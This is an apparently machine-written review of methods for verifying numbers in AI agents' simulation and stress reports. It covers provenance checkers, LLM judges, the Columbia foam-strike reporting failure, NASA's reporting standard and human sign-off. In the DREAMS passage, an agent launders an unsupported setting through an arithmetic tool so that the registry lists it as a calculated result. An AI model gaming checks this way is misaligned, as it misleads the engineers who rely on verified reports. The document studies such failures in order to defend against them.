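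Part of that share comes from correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which the scoring rules also count as a binding error. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half for each agent. The errors make up only 5 to 15% of all scored claims.

CFD has a close equivalent to the Point72 error. Engineers often simulate half a car, with a symmetry plane down the middle. If the force history gives a drag of 210 N for the half model, the whole car's drag is 420 N. An agent that reports the car's drag as 210 N has used the right file, run, component and unit, but its figure is half the correct value.

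### From filings to fields, meshes and load cases

*NumTrace*, *VeriFin* and the trading system described below come from finance, where a filing prints each number in a fixed place. The five parts of *NumTrace*'s binding carry over to simulation fairly well, but they are not enough:

| Part of the binding | In a financial filing | In a simulation report |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Company or fund | Part or surface |
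| Concept | Accounting item, such as current debt | Quantity and component, such as von Mises stress |
| Period | Quarter or year | Load case, and time step or averaging interval |
| Unit | Dollars or thousands of dollars | Pascals or megapascals |
| Scope | One firm or the whole group | Region, and half or whole model |
| Operation | Usually none, because the filing prints the number | Maximum, mean or integral, at nodes or integration points |
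| Run and mesh | The current version of the filing | The final design, with the results on every mesh |

The operation needs the most work, because a solver's field has no entry called "peak stress away from the supports". The team has to write a function that selects the elements, excludes those near the supports and takes the maximum. It should then give the function a name that both the agent and the checker use.

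*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes agents that stored 46 numbers, each with a link to its raw file. Code that reread the files got the same 46 values. A separate calculation from the raw files confirmed 44 of them to high precision. The other two, which depended on how the analysis divided up the data, agreed only to within a factor of about ten. Running the same function twice therefore does little to show that the function is correct. The team should compare a new extraction function with an independent one, or with a value that an engineer has looked up by hand, before relying on it.

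Unlike a filing, which gives one value for a company's debt, a mesh study gives several values for the same stress, one for each mesh. The checker should compare a reported stress with the result from one mesh, but it needs the results from all of them to check a claim that the stress has "converged".

When a simulation has several load cases, "The peak stress is 212 MPa" normally means the highest stress in any of them. To support that claim, the checker has to go through every load case in the specification, and it should return "unsupported" if any of them has no result.

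### Marking each number as verified

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) checks numbers when software displays the text. Solatorio designed the method at the World Bank for any system that connects a language model to structured data, such as official statistics, financial data or medical records. The system first retrieves a set of source claims, each with an identifier, an indicator, an entity such as a country, a date, a value and a unit. When the language model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of a source claim. A fixed program compares the number with that claim and displays it with a verification mark only if they match.

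The comparison follows a declared policy, which can require exact equality or allow rounding, equivalent units such as "K" for thousands, or a tolerance for words like "about". In Solatorio's example, the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. Under a policy that allows rounding to whole numbers, "6%" also gets the mark.

Solatorio proves several properties of this design. A marked number always matches some source claim under the policy. A number with a missing or false identifier never gets the mark, so it stays unverified. The model can't produce the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program adds it. A stricter policy can only reduce the set of marked numbers.

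These guarantees cover only the number and its identifier, because the comparison doesn't check the surrounding sentence. If the model writes "Malaysia grew by 5.7%" and attaches the identifier for the Philippines, the number still gets its mark. Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. Numbers without an identifier stay unmarked even if they are right, so the design is only useful if the model attaches identifiers reliably.

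An engineering team could use the design almost unchanged for copied values, but the checker should compare unrounded values with the limits. If it rounded to the nearest 10 MPa, it would accept "180 MPa" for a stress of 184.9 MPa, which is above the bracket's limit of 184 MPa.

### Keeping the agent's files out of the evidence

A checker is unreliable if the agent can write the file that the checker reads. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a financial research and trading system that excludes from its evidence any file its language model wrote or edited. Only results from approved tools and the system's own calculation engine count, and each number must come from the run that the answer cites.

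The team tested this on 24 claims about two simulated trading strategies. Eight were valid, eight used a value from the other run, and eight used invented values.

| Check | Valid claims accepted | Wrong-run claims accepted | Invented claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Value may come from either run | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Engine's files not accepted as evidence | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

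The test is small, and its claims were built to fit the rule, so it shows how the rule works but not how well it would do on real reports. The rule would also suit CFD and FEA, where agents usually write their own extraction scripts. The results table from such a script would not count as evidence, so the checker would have to read the force history or stress file directly. That would address the problem in the PHREEQC study, where agents often answered from their own files.

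Blocking can make answers less informative, as Wu and colleagues saw in four complete trials with a real model. All four saved correct results, but the system released only one full answer. It removed unsupported figures from two others, and in the last trial it did not confirm results that it had saved correctly. The system also doesn't automatically cover report files that tools generate, so an engineering team would have to add that.

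*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the record to a whole chain of simulations using density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating the properties of materials. It stores every tool output in a permanent registry under a unique identifier. An agent that uses a value in a later step must cite its identifier, and fixed code checks that the value matches the one in the registry. The citations form a graph from the first calculation to the final report.

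One run shows why such a system needs more than citations. The agent was testing a resolution setting, which works much like mesh size. The results had not settled at the highest value tried, 80, so the selection tool returned no recommendation. The agent then passed 80 through the arithmetic tool as "x", and later as "x × 1.0", so that the registry would list it as a calculated result. A language-model judge rejected both attempts. Later tests at higher values led to a setting of 95.

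Wang and colleagues also ran the system without its checks. On a problem with 26 essential steps, that version's answer was within 0.2% of a human expert's, although only 81% of the steps had succeeded. Some of the convergence tests had failed, and the resulting errors partly cancelled. With the checks on, every step succeeded and the error was 0.1%, so an engineer who looked only at the final number would have seen little difference between the two runs.

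With the checks, the models processed about 13 times as much input text. The checks also let a run continue if the checking software breaks down. That may be sensible during exploration, but a program that decides whether to release a stress report should block the report if it cannot finish its checks.

Even a careful record may not show where the solver's input values came from. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a system for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. The system keeps the request, the generated inputs, the repairs and the logs, but it does not link every input value to its origin. A value may have come from the engineer, a retrieved example, a solver default or the model's guess. Without that link, a checker can confirm that the solver used a load of 500 N but not that anyone asked for it.

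### StructureClaw

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to this kind of checker in structural engineering. It presents an agent system that stores the model, validation record, analysis results and report as linked files, and a benchmark of 150 scenarios covering beams, trusses, frames and similar structures. Fifty scenarios are standard analysis requests, and the rest involve missing or faulty information, drawings or images.

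On the standard requests, nine language models each made three attempts with the full workflow and three with only generic structural guidance. That gave 1,350 runs for each arrangement:

| Stage passed | Generic guidance | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a structural model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Produced an analysis result | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Model matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Solver results matched the reference | 24.4% | 83.6% |
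| Passed every required check | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With generic guidance, most failed runs still produced a solver result. Of the 856 runs with a result, at least 519 used a model that did not match the reference. A checker that tested only whether a model or result file existed would have missed all of these.

Some of the mismatches may be sound engineering, because the benchmark requires the same nodes and members as its reference, and an engineer could reasonably divide a structure differently. The full workflow also changed the guidance, the choice of methods and the validation, so the 61-point gain can't be credited to its linked files alone.

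Qin and colleagues' benchmark requires each displacement, reaction and member force to agree with the reference to within 1%. It first matches the nodes and members so that it compares corresponding values. But these comparisons use the solver's output, so they don't check what the agent wrote about it.

Only four of the 150 scenarios require a report. For those, the benchmark checks that the report is longer than 100 characters and that its embedded data agree with the current analysis. A report with correct embedded data could pass even if the sentence above the data is false. A language model, GLM-5.2, judges some of the other wording, but nobody has compared its judgements with those of professional engineers. The 82.9% is therefore good evidence about the agents' models and analyses, but almost no evidence about their reports.

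### Templates and free prose

A team can also prevent some errors by restricting what the agent writes. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of producing reports on brain scans and clinical trials. In the least restricted, the language model writes prose from the statistical results. In another, the model chooses which results go into a template, and fixed code prints them. In the researchers' own method, code also decides which claims the report will contain and sets their numbers, direction and strength of wording, and the model writes only the connecting sentences.

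The team generated each report several times from the same results and measured how much the numbers in the versions overlapped. With the template, the overlap was only 61.1%. Each number was printed correctly, but the model chose different ones each time. Fixing the claims in advance raised the overlap by 37.4 points for brain scans and 20.5 points for clinical trials.

A system that leaves out load case 6 every time would get a perfect score for consistency, even though its reports would be wrong. Even so, the result shows that a template solves only part of the problem if the model still chooses what goes into it.

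Simulation systems already use parts of this approach. Oza and colleagues describe how the model in CFD Forge writes its summary last, from evidence that includes the outcome of each fixed check, so the verdict exists before the model writes about it. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that calls a single reporting tool, which reads the saved data, extracts the best values and draws the figures. A reviewing agent is also instructed to recompute the best values from the data file, but it can fail to follow that instruction.

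Stress reports would probably work best if fixed code printed the values, margins and verdicts for every load case and the agent added comments in free prose, which the checker would then examine. Free prose is worth keeping because an agent may notice something that no template covers, such as a strange vibration or a suspicious default.

### Fixed code and language-model judges

A language model can check claims that fixed code can't parse, but it misses more errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the two methods on research papers written by agents. Their fixed-code checker searches the agent's files for a value that matches the reported number and scores how well the words around the number identify that source. It also compares the match with nearby decoy values to test whether the number could have matched by chance.

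The fixed checker certified 85 claims, only 23% of those it examined. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the 85 (92%). A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the valid claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

In a report with 100 numbers, a checker with these rates would certify about 23, including about two in error. A person would have to check the other 77, most of which would be correct, so "unsupported" does not mean "false". The checker should be able to certify a larger share of the numbers in simulation reports if the agent records the source of each number as it writes, because the checker would not have to infer the source from the wording. Nobody has measured this for CFD or FEA.

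Judges also differ. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second language model assess the integrity of 30 papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge. Giving the judge narrow questions and the relevant evidence seems to help. *DREAMS* asks its judges about one parameter at a time and gives them the source and the agent's reason for choosing it. In 145 test cases, five Claude models made 4 to 17 errors each. The team had refined the judges' rules on similar cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones. The language-model judges in the building-design experiment did far worse, but they had no simulator output.

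It makes sense to let fixed code decide whatever it can and to use a language model only to flag suspicious claims for a person to read. The model should be able to add flags but not remove them.

The checker needs testing too. Zhu and colleagues reviewed the failures that their scoring program had reported for Claude and found 18 kinds of mistake in the program. Correcting them raised Claude's binding score from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. An expert later estimated that the corrected program still wrongly failed about 20% and wrongly passed about 5% on binding. On the hardest questions, which asked for group totals, the expert rejected 11 of 14 sampled claims that the program had passed.

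An engineering team can measure such errors by copying reports that engineers have already checked and planting one mistake in each copy, such as a stale value, a missing factor or a swapped load case. Running the checker on the unaltered originals shows how often it raises a false alarm.

### Errors that pass every check

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because a checker examines what the report contains. Fan and colleagues describe a brain-scan analysis that found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only eight remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A report that gave only the first number would match its source exactly but mislead readers.

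A report on the motor mount could do the same by describing only load case 1. The checker can catch this by comparing the report with the specification and requiring a result for every criterion in every load case. This catches only omissions that somebody anticipated. In the cube simulation by Oza and colleagues, a report on the steady mean drag could have left out the growing sideways force, and a checker would have caught the omission only if the specification required that force to be reported.

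Emphasis is harder to check with a rule. A report could say, "The mount has a comfortable margin on yield in load case 1, and deflection in load case 2 is only slightly over its limit." Both statements are true, but the wording plays down the fact that the part fails. Fan and colleagues limit how strongly the report may word each claim, and their automatic review can lower that limit but never raise it. A similar rule could ban "comfortable" and "only slightly" for results near a limit and require the worst result to come first, but an agent could still obscure a failure with two pages of accurate detail.

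A report can also give a correct number the wrong label. In two of Wu and colleagues' trials, the tool calculated the rate at which an option loses value per day. The report gave the correct number from the right run but labeled it as an annual figure.

A similar error is easy to make in two-dimensional CFD, where OpenFOAM uses a mesh one cell thick. If the mesh is 0.1 m thick and the force history gives a lift of 50 N, the wing section produces 500 N per metre of span. A report of "50 N per metre" would still pass a check that the digits, file and run match. The checker can prevent this by storing the full label with the value and printing both itself, provided the label was set correctly in the extraction function.

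A report can also pass all these checks when the simulation itself is wrong, for example because a load is ten times too small. Wang and colleagues say their checks do not establish that a result is physically correct.

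## Report formats, human review and sign-off

A report can pass every check and still mislead the person making the decision, because that person often sees only a summary. The best-documented example predates AI agents.

### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers analysed the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and mission managers concluded that the crew was safe. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

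The engineers had used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gives it as

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ_P is its density, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, however large the piece.

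The tests behind the formula used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches (0.05 litres). The engineers estimated that the foam could be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest test piece, though the board later put the figure at 400 times. They entered a diameter of 6 inches, three times the upper limit of the validated range. But the foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within range, so a spot check of those inputs would have found nothing wrong.

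The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this prediction because the formula had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Neither reason showed how accurate the formula was at hundreds of times the tested size.

The wing's leading edge is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. The engineers had a similar formula for this material, tested with ice, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15°. In one of their scenarios the debris hit the leading edge at 21°, but they judged that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate at that angle, and did no further analysis. The foam had hit the leading edge. Warwick reported that in a test that July, a 0.76 kg piece of foam punched a hole 400 mm across in a leading-edge panel.

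The engineers knew about the gap between the foam and the test pieces, but the warning disappeared as their analysis moved up the organisation:

| Stage | Information about the model's limits |
|---|---|
| The engineers' slide | The title claimed "conservatism"; the last line gave the volumes, 1,920 against 3 cubic inches |
| 40-minute briefing to the manager of the engineering support room | The engineers stressed the size gap and the uncertainty about where the foam had hit |
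| That manager's three-minute oral summary to the mission managers, without slides | "A lot of uncertainty" about the debris size, location and angle, but nothing about the size gap |
| Log entry after the meeting | No safety issue, but a good chance of tile repairs |
| Signed minutes of the meeting | No mention of the foam strike |

The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The board quotes Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, who points out that "conservatism" referred to the models, not the predicted damage. A manager could easily have read the word as reassurance about the wing.

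At the managers' meeting, the chair asked whether "no burn through" meant no catastrophic damage. The support-room manager agreed and said that they did not see a safety issue "yet". The managers treated the analysis as a pass, but the correct verdict was "not established", because one case was still unfinished and the formula was far outside its tested range.

A prominent warning on the slide would at least have given the managers a reason to ask about the formula, but it might not have saved the crew. A flight official had told the astronauts that there were no concerns before the managers discussed the analysis, and the programme had declined to seek photographs of the wing. The engineers had also concluded from their analysis that there was no threat to safety. The board also blamed schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation.

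### NASA's reporting standard

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) draws partly on the board's findings. The current revision, NASA-STD-7009B, has 43 requirements, and NASA (2026) has published a handbook on how to apply it. When analysts report results to a decision-maker, they must include:

- **Use outside validated limits:** a warning that identifies the limit, how far the analysis exceeded it and the likely consequences.
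- **Other problems:** explicit warnings about unmet acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, solver warnings and errors, set-up problems, known defects and waived requirements, each with at least a rough estimate of its effect.
- **Uncertainty:** a numerical estimate, a description in words, or a clear statement that neither is available, along with how the analysts obtained any estimate.
- **Quality of the work:** assessments of the model and the results, the findings of technical reviews, and the qualifications of the people involved.
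- **Risk:** the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting them.

Under the first requirement, the Columbia slide could have opened with "Warning: the foam is 640 times larger than any test piece. The formula's error at this size is unknown."

Under the uncertainty requirement, an agent would have to write at least "212 MPa, error not estimated" instead of just "212.40 MPa". NASA also requires a warning when analysts have no evidence about one of the listed problems, so they can't avoid a warning by skipping a check.

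The standard requires analysts to assess and report a simulation's quality but sets no minimum, so a report on a poor simulation can comply fully. It is binding only where a NASA programme, project or contract requires it, and NASA allows programmes to tailor the requirements. An engineering team working on a small part could reasonably reduce them to a page.

### A one-page report for the bracket

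This format puts the warnings directly below the verdict:

| Field | Entry for the bracket |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the bracket design |
| Verdict | **Not met:** yield criterion with a required factor of 1.5 |
| Warnings | The peak stress has not converged. Buckling and fatigue were not checked. The load case and the location of the peak are not recorded. |
| Margin of safety | −0.13 on yield, with the factor applied once, to the stress |
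| Computed value | Peak von Mises stress of 212 MPa on the finest of three meshes |
| Uncertainty | Mesh error roughly 27%, and this estimate is itself unreliable because the stress is converging slowly; input and model errors not estimated |
| Limit | 184 MPa, from a yield strength of 276 MPa; source, type and temperature of the strength not recorded |
| Comparison with measurements | None |
| Assumptions added by the agent | Not recorded |
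| Evidence | Result files for all three meshes; links to the input files and action log to be added |
| What could change the verdict | A finer model of the fillet, or a design rule that applies the limit to a stress away from the peak |
| Responsible people | Author, reviewer and approver, each with a note of what they checked |

This page shows that the bracket fails its criterion and that a reviewer would still need to find out which load case the agent ran, although the agent's original two-sentence report seemed complete. An agent should write "not recorded" instead of deleting an empty field, because a reader is unlikely to notice a missing row.

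People will shorten the page too, so the team needs a rule that the verdict and warnings always stay together. An email about the bracket could read, "The bracket does not meet the yield criterion. The peak stress has not converged, buckling and fatigue were not checked, and the load case was not recorded."

To meet NASA's requirement on qualifications, the report should name the supervising engineer and the agent's model and version. If that version turns out to have a fault, someone can then find the affected reports.

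### Author, reviewer and approver

For *Supporting the generation of engineering analysis reports with Large Language Models* (2024), Söderqvist and Mare interviewed eight engineers in Sweden at GKN Aerospace, which makes aircraft engine components. Each stress report there has an author, who does the analysis and writes the report; a reviewer, who comments on it; and an approver, who also reviews it and has the final say. A report that fails goes through review again, and a small change can take months.

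The engineers described weaknesses that matter even more when an agent does the analysis. Reviewers had no clear rule on how thoroughly to check the scripts, material data and loads behind a report. They sometimes couldn't find these files, and sometimes skipped them when short of time. Reports can run to 100 pages, and people later in the process tend to have less time. One reviewer described having to retrace all of the author's steps.

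Authors leave out points that seem obvious to them. A human author can explain the missing assumptions when asked, but if an engineer forwards an agent's report without checking it, no person has chosen those assumptions. The engineer who requested the analysis should therefore remain its author, which means checking the inputs and assumptions before passing the report to a separate reviewer.

The interviews cover one company and one type of report, so other firms may have clearer rules. But a firm can check whether it has the same problem by asking its reviewers which input files they opened for their last report.

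Söderqvist and Mare also built reviewing tools based on language models and tested them on a report with planted errors. The versions that found a high share of the errors also produced a lot of false feedback. The tools used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

A second model is also less independent than it seems. Tan cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from another company may therefore overlook the same wrong assumption as the agent that wrote the report.

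### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It causes errors of omission, such as overlooking a missing load case because the program gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as releasing a part because the program wrongly passed it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Tan summarizes, found that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it.

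Explanations can make the problem worse. Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. An agent's fluent account of why a high stress is "only a singularity" could have the same effect on a reviewer. The reviewer should ask for evidence that could prove the account wrong, such as the stresses at that point on three meshes.

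These findings come from other kinds of work, so they don't show how often a stress engineer would miss a wrong margin in an agent's report. Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alarm, as the Columbia engineers did when they argued away an alarming prediction from their tool. People may find it easiest to accept whichever answer requires no further action, which in a design office is usually a pass.

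A sensible precaution is for the reviewer to estimate the stress by hand before reading the agent's value, because someone who has already seen "212 MPa" may be tempted to choose assumptions that give about 200 MPa.

A firm can also test its reviewers with planted errors, as it would an automated checker, provided it removes the errors before release. It needs to plant a fair number of errors to learn much. Tan describes a standard statistical rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 15% of such errors. To show that they miss no more than 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

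### Who answers for the result

An agent holds no engineering licence and cannot take professional responsibility, so that responsibility stays with people. In the United States, licensing laws generally require an engineer to be in "responsible charge" of any work they seal, which means directing and controlling it. Reading a finished report and finding it plausible would probably not meet that requirement. An engineer who specified the loads and limits, reviewed the agent's assumptions and could have changed the analysis would be much more likely to meet it.

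Tan reports that a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works in a team with a person, with sublevels based partly on how much authority the person keeps. For airborne software, the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises a formal process for qualifying development tools, and the required level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software. Neither sets rules for who signs a stress report.

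A signature is also weak evidence that the result is right. Tan makes this point about human acceptance in general, and in the wing-spar study an authorised person had to accept every AI-written draft before release. The Columbia minutes had two signatures but left out the managers' discussion of the foam strike.

A signature is more useful with a short record of what the person checked. For the bracket, a reviewer might write: "I compared the load, supports and material with the request and recalculated the yield margin. I did not check the mesh study." The approver then knows that the mesh study still needs checking and can send the report back or accept the risk. Without the record, each of the three people may assume that one of the others checked the mesh.

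A reviewer can confirm that the bracket's margin is −0.13, but only someone with authority over the design rules can decide to use the bracket anyway. NASA requires reports to give the reasons for accepting a risk.

### How much to check

Some engineers object that checking everything an agent does uses up the time it saves. If a report contains 100 numbers and each takes three minutes to trace, checking them all takes five hours. An engineer who could have done the analysis in six hours has then saved at most an hour. The reviewer's attention will also fade well before the last number.

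Reviewers can instead concentrate on the numbers that could change the decision. Tan argues that having a human review every AI contribution is cautious but doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. A fixed check suits some steps better, and an automated checker can handle much of the tracing. NASA similarly rates how critical a simulation is by the consequences of the decision and the simulation's influence on it.

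The margin of safety helps the reviewer decide how thoroughly to check a result. For the motor mount's buckling margin of +1.90 in load case 1, a rough hand calculation is enough. The yield margin of +0.10 in load case 2 leaves little room for error, so the reviewer should examine the mesh, the material strength and the location of the stress.

But margins are a poor guide if an input they share is wrong. A reviewer who looked only at small margins would have skipped the steel arm, whose margin looked large only because its load was ten times too small. So the reviewer needs to check the loads, supports, materials and units in every report, and confirm that every load case has a result, before using the margins to decide what to skip.

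For the 100-number report, a reviewer might spend half an hour on the shared inputs, 36 minutes tracing the 12 values closest to their limits, and half an hour on ten values picked at random from the other 88. That takes just over an hour and a half instead of five hours. The random sample mainly catches widespread faults. If five of the 88 values are wrong, the sample has slightly less than an even chance of including any of them.

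A firm could check less as it gains experience with an agent, but the same 3/n rule applies. After 60 similar reports without an error, the true share of faulty reports could still be about 5%. The count has to start again when the agent's model or instructions change, because the earlier reports came from a different system.

Focusing review on a few cases can fail if people choose them only by likelihood. The Columbia team identified 15 possible strike regions and angles, and the foam hit the leading edge in only one of them, so the team spent most of its effort on the tiles. A breach of the leading edge could destroy the shuttle, so that case deserved careful analysis even though it seemed unlikely.
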